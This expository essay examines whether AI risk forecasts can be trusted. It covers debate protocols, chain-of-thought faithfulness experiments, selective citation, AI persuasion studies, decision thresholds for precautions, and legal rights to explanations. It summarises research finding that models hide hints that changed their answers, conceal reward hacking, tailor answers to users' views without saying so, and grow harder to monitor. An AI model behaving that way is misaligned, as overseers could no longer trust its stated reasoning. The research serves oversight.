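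Board games show how much work debate could save. Consider a game of forty moves with ten choices at each move. A complete proof that the first player can win must answer every possible reply, which means covering 10²⁰ lines of play. But if two perfect players play the game, a judge can see who wins by watching it once. In complexity theory, a judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can check answers to problems in a class called NP, which includes the party-planning problem. With two perfect debaters, the judge can decide all problems in a class called PSPACE, which includes many games like this one and is thought to be much larger than NP.

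Irving and his colleagues tested a small version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture chose them to argue for different digits. The result was encouraging, though a pixel can mislead in fewer ways than a sentence can.

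### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a flaw without knowing where the flaw is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the flaw.

For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime. The honest debater has run a quick test showing that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors and the judge can't follow it. The dishonest debater splits the claim in two: there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range, and none in the upper half. The honest debater has to choose one half to challenge, the opponent splits that half again, and so on. After about a thousand splits they reach a single number, which the judge divides into the original. The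 honest debater had to guess at every step, so this number almost certainly isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting any argument that the other debater says has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater could then defeat every long, honest argument by making the same accusation. Risk assessments are often long enough for this to matter, as WASH-1400 was.

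Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to pick out a false one. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the disputed claim until they reach a claim a person can judge.

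Suppose the prover's argument needs all of its hundred claims to be true, and exactly one is false. In an ordinary debate, an honest opponent that can't identify the false claim has a 1% chance of challenging it. The estimator can instead assign each claim a 99% probability of being true. If the prover can't identify the false claim either, it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, so hiding the flaw doesn't help it.

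But an honest prover, whose hundred claims are all true, might face the same estimates. The whole conclusion depends on the difference between 99% and 100%, which is small enough for the judge's own errors to hide. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues therefore have to assume that correct answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change because of small errors in the estimates. They also assume that the estimator is roughly as capable as the prover and that people judge the smallest questions correctly. If these assumptions hold, an honest AI can win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one.

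Arguments about catastrophe are probably not stable in this sense, since modest changes to Carlsmith's premises changed his answer about eightfold. Careful people would also disagree on some of the smallest questions in such a debate.

### Experiments with judges who know less

Most experiments on debate use questions whose answers the researchers know, so that they can count how often the judge is right. In a common design, the debaters read a short story and the judge answers a question about it without seeing the whole text. The debaters can quote passages, and the judge can see that the quotations are genuine. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

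Early results from debate were mixed. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short exchanges of written arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, tested longer debates between people. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, replaced the human debaters with AI systems. Human judges reached 88%, up from 60% without help, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, up from 48%. Guessing would give 50%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which was reassuring because persuasive AI might have misled them.

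But in all these experiments the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when they were only better at reasoning. A forecaster's advantage over an official may be either extra information or better reasoning.

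In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19, debate helped sceptics, who began with the wrong view, but they gained about 5 points, compared with about 15 for people with mainstream beliefs.

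Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reached a less hopeful result in *Confirmation bias* (2025). They told people that an AI was usually but not always right, and asked them to decide when to accept its answers. None of the simple methods they tried helped overall, though showing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. They also re-examined an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't. That advantage will shrink as AI systems improve. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a debate has to be very good for a judge to do better by listening to it than by simply accepting the AI's answers.

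Forecasts of catastrophe pose a further difficulty because nobody has the answers needed to score the judge. María Victoria Carro and colleagues (2025) studied AI debates on subjective questions, which have no agreed answers, and found that the systems tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. They also found that speaking second was a significant advantage. Researchers could correct for the order by running each debate both ways, but it would be harder to correct for a model that tells an anxious official one thing and a sceptical official another.

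Debate could still make AIRO's forecasts easier to examine. If GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 had to argue about why their forecasts for 2050 are so far apart, the difference might turn out to depend mostly on how often monitoring software would catch an AI trying to escape, which engineers could start measuring now. It might equally depend on which historical comparison is best, in which case the judge would understand the disagreement better but have nothing to measure.

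## Whether the reasons an AI gives can be relied on

An AI system, including one debating another before a judge, can give reasons for an answer that it reached in some other way. Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks an AI whether it is safe to eat. The AI says no and explains that the mushroom has white gills, a skirt-like ring and a sac at the base of its stem, which together suggest a death cap. But it actually got the answer from the name of the picture file, "deathcap.jpg". Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the answer, so this rationale is unfaithful. The argument is still good, and anyone with the mushroom and a field guide can check it.

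Another AI says that a similar mushroom is safe because it is growing in grass, and mushrooms that grow in grass are edible. The rationale is faithful because the AI did reach its answer that way, but the rule is false, and anyone who acts on it could die.

Whether reasons produced an answer is therefore a separate question from whether they support it. The person holding the first mushroom can check every premise herself, so she needs to know only whether the reasons support the answer. If she planned to send the AI twenty more photographs, with names like "IMG_4071.jpg", and follow its advice without checking, she would be relying on its ability to recognise mushrooms, and its first answer was no evidence of that. If the AI had instead listed the same features and said "70% likely to be poisonous", she could check the features but not the step from them to 70%, so it would matter whether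 the file name had influenced the number.

Like the rationale for 70%, AIRO's rationales seldom show how a model got from its sources to its percentage. If the number came from a survey of experts that the rationale doesn't mention, a reader could check everything in the rationale and still not have checked the survey.

### Explanation and justification

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who donates blood to find out whether he has a blood-borne disease, because the donation service will test for it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automated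 decisions, between an explanation, which describes how a system reached a decision, and a justification, which gives reasons that make the decision acceptable.

Babic and colleagues think that people affected by an AI's decisions need a justification more than an explanation. One reason is that genuine explanations are hard to get. Popular tools such as LIME fit a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. The formula might show that a rejected loan applicant would have succeeded with a higher income, but the next applicant would get a different formula, and neither would describe how the model works. Another reason, also raised in the dispute over medical AI, is that people can trust things they don't understand. They trust paracetamol, for example, though scientists still don't fully know how it works. Understanding a system can also destroy people's trust in it,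 as it would if they could see that a system for allocating donated organs penalised patients who drive red sports cars.

The main analogy in *Justifiability and AI* is with an American appeals court. The appeal judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She doesn't ask what his real motives were, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor.

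This works for the parts of his decision that she reviews. But she normally accepts his view of which witnesses were credible, and if he believed the police officers because of his old job, his bias has affected a part of the case that she doesn't check. In a forecast like AIRO's, readers can't review which evidence the model looked for or how much weight it gave each piece, and those choices could account for most of the difference between 6% and 0.6%. An appeals court also has a record that both sides contributed to, whereas AIRO's models choose what to search for and cite.

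Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They mainly address ethical questions, such as who should get a kidney, rather than whether forecasts are true. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, come closer to forecasting, because they define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. On either account, a justification of AIRO's 6% would have to do more than a justification of a kidney allocation, because nobody has yet shown that the models forecast catastrophes reliably.

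### People invent reasons too

People often can't give faithful reasons for their own choices, so demanding them from an AI may seem unfair. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers describe humans as prolific "confabulators", who construct plausible stories about their choices afterwards because they have no conscious access to what drove them. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 by asking people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handing them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

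*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on such research to argue that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can generate rationales, not that it has identified the source of its decision.

Chater and Myers point out that people get along despite all this because they test each other's reasons, for example by asking what someone would say if an assumption changed, or why he said the opposite yesterday. They recommend treating AI systems the same way. Suppose a rationale from one of AIRO's models gives a report about AI agents escaping their restrictions as the main reason for raising its estimate. A tester could run the forecast twenty times with that report in the search results and twenty times without it. If the average is 6% in both sets, the report probably made little difference. (The model might have found the same facts elsewhere, so the tester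 should check for that too.) Asking the model what its estimate would have been without the report would be quicker, but the answer would be another rationale whose faithfulness is unknown.

Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass all such checks and still be unreliable, or even trying to deceive. A model that always gives too much weight to frightening news would respond to the report exactly as described in its rationale, and its estimate would still be too high.

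### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't tell what produced an AI's answer, so they plant an influence themselves and see whether the AI mentions it. They use reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before giving a final answer. A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
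3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. See whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all switched answers*

If the hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. The study used six kinds of hint on questions from two standard knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 39% of the cases in which they had changed its answer. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation wasn't a sign of candour. In another part of the study, models trained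 to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the Anthropic study as concluding that people can catch some bad behaviour by reading a chain of thought but can't rule it out. (It puts the acknowledgement rate well under 20%, lower than the figures Young reports.) The same applies to a forecast. A reader learns something important if a model writes that it is copying an expert survey, but a model may also copy one without mentioning it.

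Later results are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Young gave similar hints to 12 models that anyone can download and run. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 70% of those cases, though the rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. The models acknowledged a hint presented as a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but one presented as their own earlier answer only 36% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his standard for acknowledgement was broader, and that the model itself may have changed.

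The figures also depend on how the chains of thought are judged. In Young's main results, another AI, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three AIs, gave an overall rate of 83% instead of 70%. For hints about a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 54% and 97%, respectively. Such tests can show that one kind of influence is more likely than another to go unmentioned, but a figure like "70% faithful" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured it.

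AIRO's readers see a short rationale, not everything the model wrote while working on the forecast, and the difference probably matters a great deal. In a rough keyword count, Young found that the chains of thought mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers only about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models are suppressing the information, but they may just be leaving it out because a short answer has little room to explain how they reached it. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of what the models wrote about the hints.

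AIRO's models also get much of their information from web searches, whereas the hints in these tests were part of the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with signs of what the user already thought. The same signs, worded identically, appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, as they would if the model had looked through the user's emails. When a model's answer matched the user's view, they checked whether its chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that view.

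All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the signs came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's view from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

None of those 15 models is in AIRO, and a user's politics is a different kind of influence from a survey on a web page. Still, the results are a reason to be wary when searches influence a forecast. They also suggest a danger that an AI assistant with access to an official's emails could give her a forecast that suits her known opinions, with no record of having done so.

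*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument for each. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

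According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. At other times, a model keeps writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. A model may need to write down the steps to multiply six probabilities, as a person usually does. But it can produce "40%" for one of those probabilities without writing anything first, so its chain of thought may be a better guide to the arithmetic in a forecast than to the judgements behind it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of AIRO's four models, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor was.

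### Three true statements out of ten

A rationale can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a new pesticide is killing bees. Ten independent studies exist. Five found more dead bees near sprayed fields, and five didn't. Each study that found more deaths doubles the odds that the pesticide is harmful, and each of the others halves them. Together they multiply the odds by

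*2⁵ × (½)⁵ = 1*

so the minister should stay at 20%. But if an AI's summary describes only three of the studies that found more deaths, and the minister assumes that they are all there is, he will multiply the odds by 2³, or 8. That takes them from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. Had the summary described three of the other studies, he would have ended at 3%. In each case he could look up all three studies and find that the summary had reported them correctly.

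If the minister knew how the AI chose the studies, he could correct for it. Suppose each study has a two in three chance of finding more deaths if the pesticide is harmful and a one in three chance if it isn't, so that one such finding doubles the odds of harm. Suppose also that the AI looks at ten studies and describes three that found more deaths whenever at least three did. The chance of at least three is 99.7% if the pesticide is harmful and 70% if it isn't, so the summary multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 and should raise his estimate from 20% to 26%. If the AI had a hundred studies to choose from, it could almost certainly find three either way, and he would learn practically nothing from the summary.

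A model can cite evidence selectively without anyone intending it. AIRO's models may read dozens of pages but have room to mention only a few, and a model that has already reached a high estimate may pick the pages that support it. The test with planted hints wouldn't detect this, because a model can truthfully report that three studies influenced it and leave out the other seven.

The minister could ask the AI for the strongest evidence on the other side. In the case of the bees, three studies from each side would bring his estimate back to 20%, which is right. But if two studies had found more deaths and eight hadn't, a balanced summary with two from each side would also leave him at 20%, when all ten should take him to 0.4%. So he should ask for the number of studies on each side as well as the best ones. He also has to trust the AI to look hard for evidence against its own answer, which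 is one reason to have a rival system do the search, as in a debate.

It is better to set the search rule before anyone sees the results. The minister could ask for every study of the pesticide in a named database since 2015 that covered at least fifty hives, plus a list of any the AI left out and why. Medical researchers do something similar when they review the evidence for a treatment. The rule prevents the AI from choosing studies by their results and lets another person repeat the search. The rule doesn't help if the studies that found no harm never reached the database. This approach is harder to apply to forecasts of an AI catastrophe because there is no agreed list of relevant studies, but a rule could still cover part of the evidence, such as every incident reported in a public register during the past year.

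AIRO's models choose their own searches, so the closest substitute would be a complete log of every search and every page opened. A reader could check the log without reading all of it. If half of the pages a model opened but didn't cite contained evidence against its conclusion, a reader who picked five of those uncited pages at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that did.

Finally, somebody else could search without knowing what the first search found. Comparing the results also gives a rough idea of how many studies both searches missed. If each search finds ten relevant studies and five are the same, the second search has found half of the studies in the first. It has probably found about half of all the relevant studies, which suggests that there are about twenty. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all the studies are equally easy to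 find. Two AI systems that use the same search engine would tend to find the same popular pages, so the estimate would be too low.

### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Even an unfaithful, selective explanation might help people spot when an AI is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this works only when the explanation lets people verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. A person can either believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check whether the route crosses a wall.

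An explanation of this kind can make a person and an AI more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose an AI draws a working route through 70% of mazes and a person can solve 80% by herself. She checks every route the AI draws and solves the maze herself when the route fails. If the mazes the AI fails on are no harder than usual for her, together they will solve 70% plus 80% of the remaining 30%, or 94%. How the AI found its routes doesn't matter, and Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions like this. However, a failed attempt doesn't show that a maze has no solution.

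Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, people couldn't use the AI's explanation to verify its answer. These explanations usually showed which facts had most influenced the answer, for example by highlighting words in a review that might be fake. In 21 of the 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three they did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, people could use the explanation to verify the answer, such as a route through a maze or a passage that answered a trivia question, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

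The split is very clear, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments differed in many other ways. In the experiments that most resemble AIRO, an AI predicted something about the future, such as share prices or whether a defendant would commit another crime. All of these were among the 21 failures.

Explanations can also do harm. Several of the studies that Fok and Weld review found that people trusted an AI more when it gave an explanation, whether or not the AI was right. The added trust makes people more accurate if the AI is usually better than they are, since they would do well to copy it anyway, but less accurate if it is usually worse.

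Most of these experiments used older and simpler AI systems. In more recent tests by Recchia and colleagues, no simple method helped people overall, which gives little reason to think that language models' fluent explanations have solved the problem.

Fok and Weld's argument suggests that even partial verification could help with a forecast. An official can check whether a cited report exists and whether a named trial failed, as a reader could with FutureSearch's reasons for its 7% forecast about colds. But she can't check the percentage itself the way she could check a route by tracing it with her finger. A rationale might therefore help her reject a forecast that cites a false fact, but it might also make her trust other bad forecasts more than she would have trusted the number alone.

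### Better at persuading than debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which first appeared in June 2026, shows how well AI can now argue a case. It reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 written conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

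The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people about 8 points more than the control conversation, and AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI raised it by about 21p.

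The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

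None of this shows whether AI leads people towards the truth or away from it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people's views moved, and they told the AI systems which side to argue. The same skill could presumably have moved people the other way. On average, some of the systems made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones.

Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. This evidence is correlational, since nobody assigned the number of false claims at random. But if false claims persuade people as well as true ones do, an AI's success in persuading someone is almost no evidence that it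 is right (in Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio close to 1).

AIRO's models don't talk to readers and, as far as outsiders can tell, haven't been told to persuade. The experimental result matters more for an official who asks a chatbot why the risk is 6% and finds its answers convincing. In the experiments, a typical conversation lasted about 15 minutes, and the AI made about 37 checkable claims. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 75 minutes. The official could instead ask for the three claims that would lower the estimate most if they were false, with a source for each, and check those in six minutes.

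## When an unexplained estimate may be acted on

An official who can't tell whether AIRO's 6% estimate is right may still know enough to act on it, just as homeowners buy fire insurance without knowing how likely a fire is.

### What a precaution has to save

Suppose a precaution costs 1, in any units, and completely prevents a loss of 100. If the chance of the loss is p, the precaution saves 100 × p on average, so it pays for itself when p is above 1%. An official who thinks AIRO's 6% is four times too high, and that the real risk is 1.5%, should take the same precaution as one who accepts the 6%. Most precautions only partly work, which raises the threshold:

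*act if p > cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk that the precaution removes)*

If the precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 10%, and a risk of 6% no longer justifies it. A reader can't tell from the estimate alone what share of the risk a precaution would remove. A plan for shutting down escaped AI systems might remove much of the 6% if most of the risk comes from escapes, but almost none if most of it comes from terrorists using obedient systems.

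Some institutions set a risk threshold in advance, without considering any particular precaution. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make action compulsory. AIRO's estimate of a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 is far below that threshold, but a precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking even when the risk is too low to require it.

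### Alarms and reassurances

An official thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a hazard is real. A precaution would cost 1 and prevent a loss of 100 if it is, so it would save only 0.5 on average, and she hasn't taken it. An AI then gives a higher estimate without reasons, and she raises her own to 2%. By Bayes' rule, her odds go from 1:199 to 1:49, so she must think the AI is about four times as likely to give such an estimate if the hazard is real than if it isn't. She is still 98% sure there is no hazard, but the precaution would now save 2 on average, so she should take it.

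Her colleague in another department starts with an estimate of 2% and the precaution already in place. An AI gives him a low estimate, also without reasons, and his own falls to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, he should drop the precaution, because doing so saves him 1 and adds an expected loss of 0.5.

The same mistake can hurt one official more than the other. Suppose the AI was only repeating an old survey that both officials already knew about, so neither should have changed their mind. She has given up 1 to save 0.5, a net loss of 0.5. He has saved 1 but added an expected loss of 2, so he is worse off by 1.

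They can allow for this by estimating the probability q that the AI had new evidence. Her estimate should then be 0.5% + 1.5% × q, which is above 1% when q is above one third. His should be 2% − 1.5% × q, which is below 1% only when q is above two thirds. He therefore needs to be twice as confident as she does that the AI had new evidence. This isn't a general rule, because the two fractions would swap if the precaution cost 1.5 instead of 1.

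One reason to treat an AI's reassurance more strictly than its alarms is that silence is often weaker evidence. Suppose an AI raises false alarms about 10% of harmless things. An alarm would justify raising a risk estimate from 0.5% to 2% if the AI catches at least 41% of real hazards. For its silence to justify lowering an estimate from 2% to 0.5%, it would have to catch at least 78% of them.

A company can respond to an alarm with an inquiry or a short pause, and end it if nobody finds anything. If it pauses a training run for two weeks, it loses two weeks. If it removes a safeguard because of a low risk estimate, it can restore the safeguard later but can't undo whatever happened in the meantime. An alarm also usually gives investigators somewhere to start looking, while an estimate that the risk is low seldom does.

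People who want to remove a safeguard often save money by doing so, and may have asked five AIs for a risk estimate and passed on only the lowest. Campaigners for a safeguard can likewise pass on only the highest, so in either case the official should ask to see every estimate that anyone obtained.

### When alarms get expensive

Precautions that each look prudent can together cost more than the losses they prevent. The AI in the earlier example raised 110 alarms about 1,000 suspected hazards, and 12 of the alarms were genuine. If every alarm leads to a precaution that costs 1, the precautions cost 110 and prevent losses of 1,200. If each precaution costs 20, they cost 2,200 to prevent the same losses. After 98 false alarms, staff may also ignore the next real one.

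A precaution can injure people too. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one person in 100,000 Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Some advisers had favoured making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, according to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's official 1978 study. Stockpiling was the more reversible choice, but it carried risk too. Others objected that flu could spread faster than anyone could distribute the vaccine.

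"Better safe than sorry" is poor advice unless someone has worked out what harm the precaution would do and how much it would cost. It works well for inquiries, stockpiles and extra monitoring, but badly for precautions that themselves cause deaths or are very expensive.

### Paying for a check

An official who is unsure can also pay to find out more. Suppose a perfect test could tell her whether the hazard is real. Without the test, she would choose the cheaper of taking the precaution, which costs 1, and accepting the risk, which costs 100 × p on average. With the test, she would need the precaution only when the hazard is real, at an average cost of p. The most she should pay for the test is therefore

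*the smaller of 1 and 100 × p, minus p*

A test is worth 0.98 when her estimate is 2%, which is nearly the whole cost of the precaution. It is worth about 0.5 at 0.5% and about 0.01 at 0.01%. A test is worth most when her estimate is close to the threshold, because she is most likely to be making the wrong choice there.

Real tests are imperfect. Suppose her estimate is 2%, and she can buy a test that catches 90% of real hazards and wrongly flags 20% of harmless cases. The test will report a hazard 21.4% of the time, and she will then pay 1 for the precaution. If it reports no hazard, the remaining risk is about 0.25%, low enough to skip the precaution. Before the price of the test, her expected cost is 0.214 for precautions plus 0.2 for missed hazards, or about 0.41, compared with 1 if she takes the precaution without testing. The test is therefore worth buying at any price below about 0.59.

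If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the same test would be worthless. The precaution would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.1%, so she should take it even if the test indicated no hazard. A check is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change what somebody does. A weak check therefore can't justify skipping a precaution against a very large loss, however cheap the check is.

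The same applies to asking an AI for its reasons. Suppose an explanation might move an official's risk estimate from 6% to 3%. It would not change her decision if she would fund a research programme at any risk above 1%, but it could if she would act only above 5%. If checking takes a month and the hazard could strike in that time, she could take a reversible precaution for the month and then decide whether to keep it.

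### What a government owes the people who pay

So far the official has been weighing harms as if they would all fall on her. They usually fall on other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to the public. She can get that explanation only from the forecaster. By contrast, someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

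Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters especially when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The people and companies who benefit from such models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies and other private decision-makers using the same forecasts.

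One reply is that waiting for complete reasons before acting is also a choice under uncertainty. A government that leaves open models alone assumes the risk is low enough, and reasonable people reject that assumption too. If the forecasters are right, people will die because of the delay, also without having been given reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that whoever restricts others bears the burden of proof. This is persuasive when people risk their own lives, as mountaineers do, but much less so when a company's product might kill strangers. Governments make manufacturers show that a new pesticide is safe before they sell it.

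An official can sometimes justify a decision publicly without being able to justify the risk estimate. If a reporting rule is worth its costs at a risk of 0.5%, she can show how she calculated those costs and explain that the rule is justified under either the 6% estimate from AIRO's models or the 2% estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's human experts. A critic would then have to argue that both estimates are more than four times too high. But if a ban on open models is justified only if the risk is at least 4%, the case for it depends on preferring AIRO's estimate to the experts'. People harmed by the ban are entitled to know why she preferred it, and telling them that the AI's estimate is 6% doesn't explain that.

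Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against using unexplained estimates to impose expensive restrictions, but weak against using them to order an inquiry or require companies to report accidents.

### A prison sentence and a phone contract

Courts have had to decide what people are entitled to when a hidden calculation is used against them. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit more crimes, rated him a high risk. The judge cited the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the program had weighed the information about him.

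In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges could consider risk scores but could not use them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required every score to come with written warnings to the judge, including that the weighting is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the program on people in Wisconsin, and that researchers in some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders too high.

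The warnings give a judge reasons to discount the score but don't indicate by how much. The requirement for independent reasons protects defendants better, because it stops the score from determining the sentence by itself. But if the other reasons must be enough to support the sentence, it is hard to see what legitimate role the score has.

European law gives people a stronger right to reasons. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that the customer might not pay. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that an agency could explain how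 far different personal data would have changed the result. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

This kind of explanation lets people catch mistakes in the data held about them. A customer who learns that a higher income would have changed the result can check whether the agency has the right income on file. The explanation doesn't show whether income is a good predictor of who pays phone bills. That would have to be tested on many customers.

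Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously harmed by a decision that an organisation makes using a "high-risk" AI system for certain listed purposes, including hiring and credit. They can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it before then.

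None of this gives anyone a right to an explanation of AIRO's 6%, although people could lose far more than a phone contract through a law based on it. A right like the Austrian customer's wouldn't help much, because the customer knew the right income, while an ordinary citizen has no special knowledge of whether AI systems will escape control. An expert has to check a forecast like that on the public's behalf.

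### Licensing what nobody can see into

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that hospitals and regulators let a surgeon operate without a theory of her cognition. They need evidence that she is competent at a particular job, a way to monitor her results, and a procedure for taking away her licence. The paper proposes that authorities should approve AI systems for particular uses in a similar way, with six conditions: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for people to appeal, and a way to withdraw approval. A system that doesn't meet a required condition doesn't get approval, however well it does on the others.

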